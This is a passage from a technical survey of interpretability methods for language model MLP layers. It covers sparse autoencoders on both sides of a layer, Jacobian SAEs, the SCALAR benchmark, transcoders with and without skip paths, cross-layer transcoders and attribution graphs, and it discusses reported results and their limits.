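Language models provide some indirect evidence. If a model corrects errors between layers, as deep computation in superposition requires, it should be more sensitive to a change along a feature's direction than to a change of the same size along a mixture of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They obtained candidate directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home"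 and "She ran home". They then turned the residual stream towards one direction or a mixture of two, usually at layer 2, and measured how much the stream changed near the end of the model.

The researchers summarised the results with an exponent p. At p = 2, no set of directions is special in the way that superposition requires. When p is above 2, a mixture of directions has less effect than its components. The exponent was about 2.3 for directions from prompt pairs and about 2 for random directions. SAE directions, which they tested in one model, also gave an exponent above 2, but smaller than the one for prompt pairs.

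The effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally effective directions has to be only about 5% larger than either one alone to have the same impact. This result fits the prediction, but a model could be especially sensitive to meaningful directions without sharing neurons among functions. The measurement also spans nearly the whole model, including its attention layers, so it doesn't show which MLP layers correct errors or what code their neurons use.

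## What sparse autoencoders on both sides of the layer leave unexplained

The networks in these experiments had a label on every input and output. In a language model, SAEs have to supply the labels. Suppose we train one SAE on the vectors that enter an MLP f and another on the vectors that leave it. Farnik and colleagues then write the layer as a function from input latents to output latents:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x

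In f_s, the input SAE's decoder d_x turns a few active latents into a vector, the original MLP f processes that vector, and the output SAE's encoder e_y turns the result into another small set of active latents. The inputs and outputs of f_s are sparse and mostly readable, but f still contains all of the layer's neurons.

We can run f_s on any input, but we don't have a description of it that is simpler than the MLP, and we are unlikely to find one by trial and error. The dictionaries that Farnik and colleagues trained for Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, have 65,536 latents for the MLP's inputs and as many for its outputs. There are more than two billion pairs of input latents to test, each at many combinations of strengths, and even that would not cover how they all interact, because 32 are active at a time.

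### Two ways to compute an AND

Let a and b be the activations of two input latents, "Dallas" and "a question about a US state", scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The output latent is "Texas". A layer could compute it with one neuron:

threshold layer: y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

It could also use two neurons:

minimum layer: y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − b)

The second formula returns the smaller of a and b. The two layers agree whenever a or b is exactly 0 or 1. If a is 0, both return 0, and if a is 1, both return b. If at least one of the two latents were absent or at full strength on every token we have collected, the SAE records for the two layers would match on all of them. But at a = b = 0.5, the threshold layer returns 0 and the minimum layer returns 0.5, so a prompt that only weakly suggests Dallas and a question could lead to different answers.

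Even when the two layers give the same output, they can depend on their inputs differently. At a = 1 and b = 0.9, both return 0.9. In the threshold layer, a small change in either input changes the output by the same amount, so the derivatives are (1, 1). In the minimum layer, only small changes in b affect the output, so the derivatives are (0, 1). Someone who drew an arrow wherever the derivative is large would connect "Dallas" to "Texas" in the threshold layer but not in the minimum layer. Yet deleting "Dallas" by setting a to 0 brings the output to 0 in both.

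With so few neurons, we can tell which layer we have by looking at the weights. In a real layer, each link between an input latent and an output latent runs through thousands of neurons, the links change with the input, and the SAEs reconstruct the layer's inputs and outputs only partially.

### Links through thousands of neurons

Let d_j be the decoder direction of input latent j and e_i the encoder direction of output latent i. While both latents are active, a small change in latent j changes latent i at the rate

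J_ij = Σ_n (e_i · w_n) σ'(z_n) (r_n · d_j)

Here r_n and w_n are the read and write vectors of neuron n, and σ'(z_n) is the slope of the nonlinearity at that neuron's current input. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The sum has one term per neuron, so it has 4,096 terms in Pythia-410m.

Chance alone would make nearly all of these links nonzero. If all the vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions in the model's 1,024-dimensional stream, each dot product would typically be about 1/32 in size. With half the neurons on, a link would be about √2048/1024, or 0.044. A single neuron that reads exactly d_j and writes exactly e_i would contribute 1, which is much larger than any one chance link. But 32 active input latents of equal strength would together add random contributions of about 0.25 to every output latent.

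*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a post on training for sparser links, reports that in practice each SAE latent is usually slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier latents, whose weak effects can add up to a large one. The post quotes Stefan Heimersheim, who observed that one latent seems to affect more latents in the next layers than people can easily understand.

Some of the density comes from the SAEs themselves, which often split a broad feature into many narrow ones. An output latent that depends on "animal" may then have separate links to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCALAR* that SAEs may also split a feature in one layer but not in the next, which creates links that are artefacts of training the SAEs separately.

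For a minority of latents, one neuron probably dominates the sum. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 latents and differing only in their random seed. They counted a latent as matching a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity beyond ±0.5 with that neuron's write vector. Only 4.39% of latents matched a neuron, but they made up 19.2% of all latent activity. Of these matching latents, 83.4% had a close counterpart in the other SAE, compared with 1.20% of the rest. Most links therefore depend partly on the SAE's random seed.

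### Links that change with the input

The slopes σ'(z_n) depend on the whole input, so J_ij changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. In a gated layer, the links change even when no neuron switches. The derivative of a gated neuron's activation σ(g)u is

σ'(g) u w_gate + σ(g) w_up

and both terms vary continuously with the two readings g and u.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a latent for Polish surnames at the input of an MLP. An experiment on one sentence might show that this latent activates some output latent. On another sentence, English surnames might activate the same output latent, or Polish surnames might fail to. One could average the effect over many sentences, but the average doesn't measure how much the connection mattered in any particular one. They solve this by replacing the MLP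 with a transcoder, which makes the connections between latents in different layers independent of the input.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Suppose a and b are both 0.55 in the threshold layer, so the output is 0.1. If the input SAE reconstructs each as 0.5, an error of 9%, the output becomes 0. A small reconstruction error can therefore eliminate an output when the input is near a neuron's threshold.

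The errors in real SAEs are often larger than this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B left 6% of the variance unexplained on the study's prompts after layer 0, and 53% after layer 22. The researchers calculated the missing part on each original input and added it back, so that inserting the SAEs did not change the model's output. This is a sensible way to study the latents, but it leaves much of the signal in a remainder that has no labels.

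A high explained-variance score can mislead too. Some models have "massive activations", a few values far larger than the rest, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a dictionary that explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the variance outside that direction. If only 0.1% of the variance lies elsewhere, missing a third of it lowers the score by only about 0.03 percentage points.

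Massive activations also affect which latents look important. A few latents can combine in more than one way to build the dominant direction, so each training run does it differently. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

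Larger dictionaries may not recover everything that remains. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector. The other half seems to contain fewer features the SAE hasn't learned, and new SAEs trained on it did worse than those trained on the predictable half. It still accounts for a proportional share of the performance the model loses when reconstructions replace the real activations.

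### Dictionaries on the hidden activations

One could instead put the dictionary inside the layer, as Bricken and colleagues did with their one-layer model of 512 neurons. They wanted a decomposition in which people can tell when each latent is active and understand its effects on later computation, and in which the latents together account for a significant part of what the layer does. None of these criteria concerns how the layer computes a latent from the residual stream.

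Their Arabic-script latent shows how much this approach can achieve. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. The latent often failed to activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a second Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random seed, and its dictionary contained an Arabic latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent's.

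None of this explains how the layer produces the latent. The 27 neurons that contribute most to its direction each have their own read vector and threshold. They can be on or off in 2²⁷ (about 134 million) combinations, and each combination gives a different linear formula for their combined activity. Real text surely produces far fewer combinations, but the dictionary doesn't show which ones matter or why.

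*Some additional SAE thoughts*, by a researcher who worked on the original SAE paper, calls this problem troubling because a feature seems to be spread over very many neurons, and the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

Features are not spread completely evenly across the neurons. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* measured the kurtosis of each latent's coefficients on the neurons. A direction unrelated to the neuron axes would have an excess kurtosis of about zero, and almost all the latents had a higher value. The neurons therefore matter to how the features are arranged, even though most features can't be reduced to a few neurons.

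A dictionary on the hidden activations simplifies only the output side of the layer. A link from an input latent to a hidden latent is still a sum over many neurons, and it still changes when those neurons switch on or off. The extra dictionary also adds its own reconstruction error.

### Fitting a simpler map

One can also try to learn a simple map from the input latents to the output latents, without tracing links through the neurons. *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* (2023) did this for Pythia-70m. A linear map predicted most output latents nearly as well as a small MLP trained on the same task, though the cut-off for "nearly" was somewhat arbitrary.

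With a penalty that favoured few connections, some of the resulting formulas were easy to read. One output latent in layer 1 was approximately

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

where each quoted word stands for an input latent that is active on that word. The post describes this as a weighted OR. But a token can't be two of these words at once, so a sum, a maximum and a true OR would give almost the same results on real text. The fitted formula therefore doesn't tell us which of these functions the MLP computes, as with the threshold and minimum layers.

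A few latents were strongly nonlinear, and many of these had very high activations on the first tokens of a text or on its first full stop or line break. The post describes its results as correlational, because the learned map predicts the output latents without using the MLP's weights.

### Training dictionaries for sparse links

Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik and colleagues introduced, keep the real MLP and look for dictionaries in which its links are sparse. They train the input and output SAEs together on the loss

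L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

The first two terms measure how well the SAEs reconstruct their vectors (up to averaging), and the last penalises the links. For a given sum of squares, the penalty is lowest when a few links account for nearly all of that sum. For example, the links (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, while (0.71, 0.71) have a penalty of 1.42. The constant λ weights the penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs.

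The full Jacobian would be far too large to compute. With 32,000 latents at each end and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion entries. But TopK SAEs allow only k latents to be active at each end. Farnik and colleagues include the TopK step in f_s, which makes the derivative zero for every inactive latent, and only a k × k block remains:

J_active = (E W_out) · D · (W_in A)

The k rows of E are the encoder directions of the active output latents, the k columns of A are the decoder directions of the active input latents, and D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. With k = 32, the block has 1,024 entries. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes and training one ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

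During training, the MLP receives the real vector x instead of the reconstruction x̂. Using x̂ made training unstable, because the output SAE's data shifted every time the input SAE changed.

Farnik and colleagues report that the penalty greatly reduced the number of large links in three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In Pythia-410m, the link between the median pair of latents averaged about 0.0007 in size, while the link between one strong pair reached 0.40. Reconstruction was only slightly worse up to a λ of about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and 1 for Pythia-70m, but it worsened quickly beyond that. Nearly all of the loss was in the output SAE, and the researchers leave the reason open. The latents were about as easy to describe as those of ordinary SAEs.

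The links themselves proved harder to interpret. The paper shows five of the strong pairs in Pythia-410m:

| Input latent is active on | Output latent is active on |
|---|---|
| Words before *'t*, such as *didn* | The same |
| *there* weakly, and *may* or *would* after it strongly | Both |
| Parts of German names | The same |
| *non-* | The same |
| Text about food service | The same |

In most of these pairs, the layer adds a feature that is already present at its input. This may be useful to the model, but it reveals little about how the layer computes something new. Farnik and colleagues chose the examples to show common patterns and call the interpretation of such pairs "very subtle and complex". In a small sample from Pythia-70m, the correlations between a link's strength and the activity of its latents were only about 0.1, although they had expected links to be stronger when their latents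 were more active.

### Smaller or sparser

A penalty on the sum of the links can shrink every link without making the pattern sparser. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing different norms of the Jacobian. For example, if four links of sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1 all shrink by half, their sum falls from 6 to 3 and the largest falls from 3 to 1.5. If only the three small links vanish, the sum also falls to 3, but the largest stays at 3. Norms that depend mainly on the largest entries therefore distinguish the two cases. In Pythia-70m, the links became slightly smaller overall, but most of the effect was an increase in sparsity.

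The comparison with random models is less secure. Farnik and colleagues also trained both kinds of SAE on transformers whose weights they reset to random values. For both kinds, the links were sparser in the trained models, and the penalty increased sparsity much more there. This is encouraging because earlier work found that ordinary SAE latents are about as easy to describe in a random transformer as in a trained one. But they measured sparsity as the share of links above fixed thresholds. If training had only halved the MLP's output, every link could have become smaller and the trained model would have looked sparser. Their analysis of norms doesn't rule this out, because it addresses the effect of the penalty rather than the effect of training.

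Even a measure that corrects for overall size would depend on the units of each latent. Stretching the residual stream along an output feature's direction, and adjusting the rest of the model to match, would make every link into that feature larger without changing the computation.

### Nearly linear, one latent at a time

A Jacobian describes only small changes. To see whether the links also predict large ones, Farnik and colleagues varied one input latent, held the others fixed, and plotted the response of one output latent. In a sample of 10,000 of these curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to some point and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had other shapes. When they subtracted 1 from input latents, whose median activation is 2.5, the size of the link almost exactly predicted the size of the resulting change for 97.7% of pairs in Pythia-410m.

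The remaining 2.3% could still matter, because it amounts to about 24 of the 1,024 active pairs per token, or nearly one for each active output latent. In a similar analysis of Pythia-70m, most of the exceptions had a link near zero, but the output changed a lot because the subtraction pushed the latent past a jump. The minimum layer has the same problem at a = 1 and b = 0.9, where the link from a is zero but removing a brings the output to zero.

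A function can also be linear in each input separately without being linear overall. Consider a third way to compute the AND:

product layer: y = ab

This agrees with the threshold and minimum layers whenever a or b is 0 or 1. With b held fixed, y is a straight line in a, so every link would look linear in an experiment that varies one latent at a time. But the slope of that line is b, so the link from "Dallas" to "Texas" would be 0 without a question about a state and 1 with one. That f_s is nearly linear is good evidence that its derivatives describe the links on a given token, but it doesn't show that the same links hold on other tokens.

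*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* makes a related criticism of Jacobian SAEs. Only a few input latents strongly affect an output latent at any one token, but these latents can differ from token to token. The post instead trains a fixed set of connections, so that two latents are either always connected or never. In its early results on Pythia-70m, many latents and connections were interpretable, but reconstruction was poor and many latents were never active.

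### Sparser links at the expense of the model

One might object that the penalty changes only the dictionaries, not the MLP, so it makes the dictionaries' links sparser without revealing anything about the model. Farnik and colleagues could reply that f_s contains the model's own MLP, so if a good dictionary with sparse links exists, that is a fact about the MLP. This reply depends on the dictionary still being good, and an output SAE could also reduce the penalty by leaving out whatever depends on many inputs.

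The SCALAR benchmark tests both sparsity and reconstruction. Fillingham and colleagues rank all the links between two dictionaries by importance, keep only the top n, and compute each output latent from the input latents still connected to it. They use the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, and repeat this for many values of n. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against n, so a lower score is better.

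They applied it to a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Each dictionary had 512 latents, which gives 262,144 possible links across a layer. They tried 12 values of λ for the Jacobian SAEs and kept the best one for each layer. The scores, in thousands, were:

| Layer | Ordinary SAEs | Jacobian SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 156.9 | 141.6 |
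| 3 | 134.7 | 153.6 |

The penalty helped in the two middle layers and hurt in the first and last (layers 0 and 3). Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but these scores add up to an improvement of only about 1%. The total improves by about 8% if layers 0 and 3 keep their ordinary SAEs. The researchers suggest that they may have missed the best values of λ, or that the first and last layers may be harder to sparsify.

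They also calculated a second score, which compares the predictions with those of the model after inserting both SAEs with all their links intact. This leaves out most of the reconstruction error and so measures the sparsity of the links more directly. In layer 2, the two scores moved in opposite directions once the penalty was strong:

| λ | Compared with the original model | Compared with the model plus SAEs |
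|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156.9 | 102.7 |
| 0.0033 | 141.6 | 70.7 |
| 0.0047 | 249.0 | 25.3 |
| 0.01 | 402.7 | 9.5 |

With the strongest penalty, the links were much easier to prune than with ordinary SAEs (the second score was 91% lower), but the dictionaries described the model much less well (the first score was more than twice as high). The objection is therefore correct for strong penalties, although a weaker penalty improved both scores in this layer. In layer 3, no penalty improved either score.

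These results come from a tiny model, and the score is a poor measure of circuits small enough for a person to read. The curve's horizontal axis counts links, so half of it covers circuits that keep more than 131,000 of the 262,144 links.

Fillingham and colleagues also propose Staircase SAEs, in which each later dictionary contains all the latents of the earlier ones and adds new ones. They used these across larger parts of the model, including the MLP together with the residual connection that carries the stream past it. There, the total score was 19% lower than for ordinary SAEs. The relative score, which divides the total by the number of possible links, improved by 60%, because the staircase has twice as many possible links. Across whole transformer blocks, the total score was 29% higher but the relative score was 63% lower. The comparison therefore depends heavily on this division,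 and the researchers acknowledge that adding inactive latents can make the relative score look better.

The method worked reasonably well in GPT-2 small, improving the relative score by 38.7%. In a blind comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind, people found them about equally interpretable. But between 55% and 75% of the active latents in a Staircase SAE came from earlier dictionaries, so much of its advantage probably comes from representing features that pass through unchanged, which involves little computation by the MLP.

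## Replacing the layer with a wider and sparser one

Even when researchers train dictionaries for sparse links, every link still runs through the original MLP's neurons. A transcoder is a replacement MLP with many more hidden units. Researchers train it to produce the original's output from the same input while keeping only a few units active at a time.

### How a transcoder works

The formulas are those of an SAE with a different target:

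s = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is an estimate of its output y. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimise

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ s_i

where λ weights the L1 penalty. Predicting y is harder than reconstructing it as an SAE does, because the transcoder receives only x. An earlier attempt to distil the MLP of a tiny story-writing model into a wider, sparser one had reproduced the layer much less accurately than an SAE did.

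Each latent works like a ReLU neuron, with its encoder direction as the read vector and its decoder direction as the write vector. If 32 latents are active on a token, the estimated output is a sum of 32 decoder directions plus a constant, and we can inspect each latent to see what it detected and wrote. The extra width makes this sparsity possible because functions no longer have to share units. For example, one latent could serve only to detect "Dallas" together with a question about a US state and write "Texas".

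### The fixed part of a connection

Suppose transcoders replace the MLPs in layers 3 and 7. If latent i in layer 3 has activation s_i and decoder direction d_i, it adds s_i d_i to the residual stream. Latent j in layer 7 takes a reading of the stream along its encoder direction e_j, so latent i directly contributes

e_j · (s_i d_i) = s_i (d_i · e_j)

The activation s_i depends on the input, but the product d_i · e_j is a fixed virtual weight, like those between neurons. If the product is 0.4, latent i contributes 1.2 to latent j's reading when its activation is 3 and 0.2 when its activation is 0.5. Unlike a link between SAE latents, this one involves no neuron slopes, because the only nonlinear step between the two directions is the rescaling of the stream, which researchers hold fixed. The contributions add up to latent j's reading, which then passes through a ReLU to give its activation.

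Latents at earlier token positions can also contribute, through attention heads. If we hold a head's attention weights fixed, its output is linear in what it copies from each position. A latent's contribution through that head is then the attention weight on its position times s_i times another fixed product, e_j · (W_OV d_i), where W_OV is the matrix the head applies to what it copies. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given and don't explain how the model computes them.

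Replacing d_i with a token's embedding shows how strongly that token directly activates a latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens include *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which suggests that the latent detects Polish and similar surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much can be learned from such information by trying to work out what latents detect without reading any text. For one latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they traced the strongest contributions back to first-layer latents. Those at the current position responded to semicolons, and those at earlier positions responded to surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the layer 8 latent detects semicolons inside citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The test was not completely blind, because first-layer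 latents often respond to a single token, so knowing which ones contributed is almost the same as reading the text.

### The first comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with each reconstruction and measured how much prediction loss rose at different numbers of active latents. The transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

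In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable and 38 of 50 latents from an SAE on the MLP's input. That difference is too small to show that transcoder latents are more interpretable. Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

Dunefsky and colleagues' most detailed case study uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already shown that neurons in the layer-10 MLP play an important part in this behavior. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the prompt with 100 different start years, ranked the layer's latents and neurons by how much their activations varied, then kept the top few and set the rest to zero.

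With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder latents preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. The three most variable latents activate for start years in certain ranges and promote the years that follow. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply because it promoted all years about equally. The full transcoder gives a sparse account of most of the behaviour, but it did not recover all of the original layer's performance.

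### Adding a linear path

A transcoder with k active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most k directions. A real MLP usually has many more active neurons and can respond along many more directions. If the MLP rotates or rescales a large part of the stream, for example, a sparse set of latents will imitate it poorly. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path from input to output:

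ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

They compared these skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In the results below, 32 latents are active at a time. The readability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell which passages activate that latent. The loss increase is how much the original model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the MLP's output.

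| Model | Readability, SAE | Readability, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410m | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

For Pythia-160m, an ordinary transcoder had a readability of 78.7%, nearly as high as the skip transcoder's, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. So in this model, the gain in readability came mostly from predicting the output from the input, and the gain in accuracy came from the linear path.

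The linear path preserves the fixed connections, because it only adds terms of the form e_j · (W_skip d_i), which don't depend on the input either. But W_skip is a dense matrix with no labelled parts, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. Some of the layer's effect therefore moves from the readable latents into a matrix that hasn't been interpreted, though that part of the effect can't be conditional because the path is linear.

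### Writing to several layers

A model may strengthen the same feature in one layer after another, and separate transcoders then need a new latent for it each time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to avoid this. Each latent reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer and for every later one. The estimated MLP output at layer 3, for instance, is

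ŷ_3 = W_1→3 s_1 + W_2→3 s_2 + W_3→3 s_3

where s_1, s_2 and s_3 are the latent activations in the first three layers. The researchers trained all layers together on the sum of their reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty. They did this for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced it to latents in layer 1. This explanation is much shorter, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, it leaves that out.

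The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active latents per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 235 latents and 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Replacing all the MLPs with their reconstructions gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. But errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones and can grow from layer to layer.

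To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct these errors. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and rescaling factors, and hold these fixed. At each layer and token position, they also add a constant equal to the MLP's real output minus its reconstruction. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

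An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model influence one another. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error corrections and the most likely output tokens. The edge from latent i to latent j is

s_i × (the sum of all linear paths from i's decoder directions to j's encoder direction)

The paths run directly along the residual stream or through attention heads, whose weights are fixed. The edges into a latent add up exactly to its reading, so together they account for all of its activity. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains the errors.

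The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. Their default settings keep about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then group latents with similar roles by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

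Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out the state first and then the capital, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents. Latents for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" latents both feed a "say Austin" group, which promotes the final answer. The model therefore seems to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

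They tested this account on the original model by suppressing groups of latents, setting them to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals.

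Finally, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and took the "California" latents from that run. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer, which lists of SAE latents alone could not have established. The experiment doesn't show how the MLPs' own neurons compute "Texas" from "Dallas", because the connections in the graph are the transcoder's weights, not the model's.

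Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

### How much of a graph the latents explain

Two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes. Suppose 80% of the influence on an output token comes from one latent and 20% from an error node. The latent gets 70% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 30% from another error node. The *completeness score* averages the shares that don't come directly from error nodes, here 80% and 70%, giving more weight to more influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that we can trace back to the prompt without reaching an error node, here 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

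Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the 18-layer model:

| | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoders | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Completeness is nearly the same for both, so the large difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. As a rough check, keeping 80% of the influence at each of 2.3 steps leaves 60%, and keeping 78% at each of 3.7 steps leaves 40%.

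Error nodes are sometimes too numerous for researchers to follow the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The scores also don't measure some gaps. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a latent for text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that information acted through the attention weights, which the method holds fixed. A follow-up method, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs. Graphs also omit inactive latents by default, even though a model's answer may depend on one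 latent having suppressed another.

### What holds across prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while the fixed products describe connections on every prompt. Unfortunately, those products include interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They got more sensible lists by multiplying each connection V_ij from latent i to latent j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

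V_ij × (average of s_i s_j) / (average of s_j)

This correction ranks some connections with tiny weights highly just because their latents are often active together. It also handles inhibition poorly, since a latent that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

Restricting the analysis to one kind of task worked better. Among latents active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense. A latent for numbers ending in 6 and 9, for example, promotes sums ending in 5. Such "lookup" latents are necessary because no single latent can detect a sum directly. Suppose a latent is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each reading is one term for the first number plus one for the second, so the readings for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total as the first two. At least one of them must be high enough to activate the latent, even though neither sum is 5. This constraint doesn't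 apply to a gated neuron, which multiplies two readings, so a transcoder may need steps that a gated layer does not.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how much a graph can depend on its prompt. It describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with 589,824 latents, whose replacement model reached 59% token accuracy. In the graph for a war that began in 1711, one influential latent promoted two-digit end years above about 12 but hardly depended on the start year, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only for start years between 6 and 14. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied, by contrast, adjusted to the start year. Goodfire suggests that there may be many similar latents for other ranges, in which case the general rule would be spread over latents that never appear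 in the same graph.

### Open releases and results from 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the method on many open models. Anthropic has released a library for making attribution graphs, and in 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, added a tool from the OpenMOSS group whose graphs include attention. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders with and without linear paths for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Researchers still use separate transcoders for larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, studies planning in the Qwen-3 models with transcoders that have 163,840 latents each.

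The main reason for this is the computing resources required. A cross-layer transcoder for a model with 36 layers needs 666 decoder matrices, while separate transcoders need 36. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million latents for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers. Their method allows 360 active latents per token and chooses the strongest across all layers together, so harder layers can get more of them. It uses exactly 360 on every token, which let them speed up each training step 2.9-fold by skipping inactive latents. They compared it with two alternatives, one that gives every layer 10 latents and one that learns a threshold for each latent:

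| Method | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Learned thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The method with learned thresholds has the worst reconstruction but a higher replacement score than the one with 10 latents per layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more routes through the graph. The scores are therefore hard to compare across transcoders with different numbers of active latents, and even harder to compare across different models and prompts.

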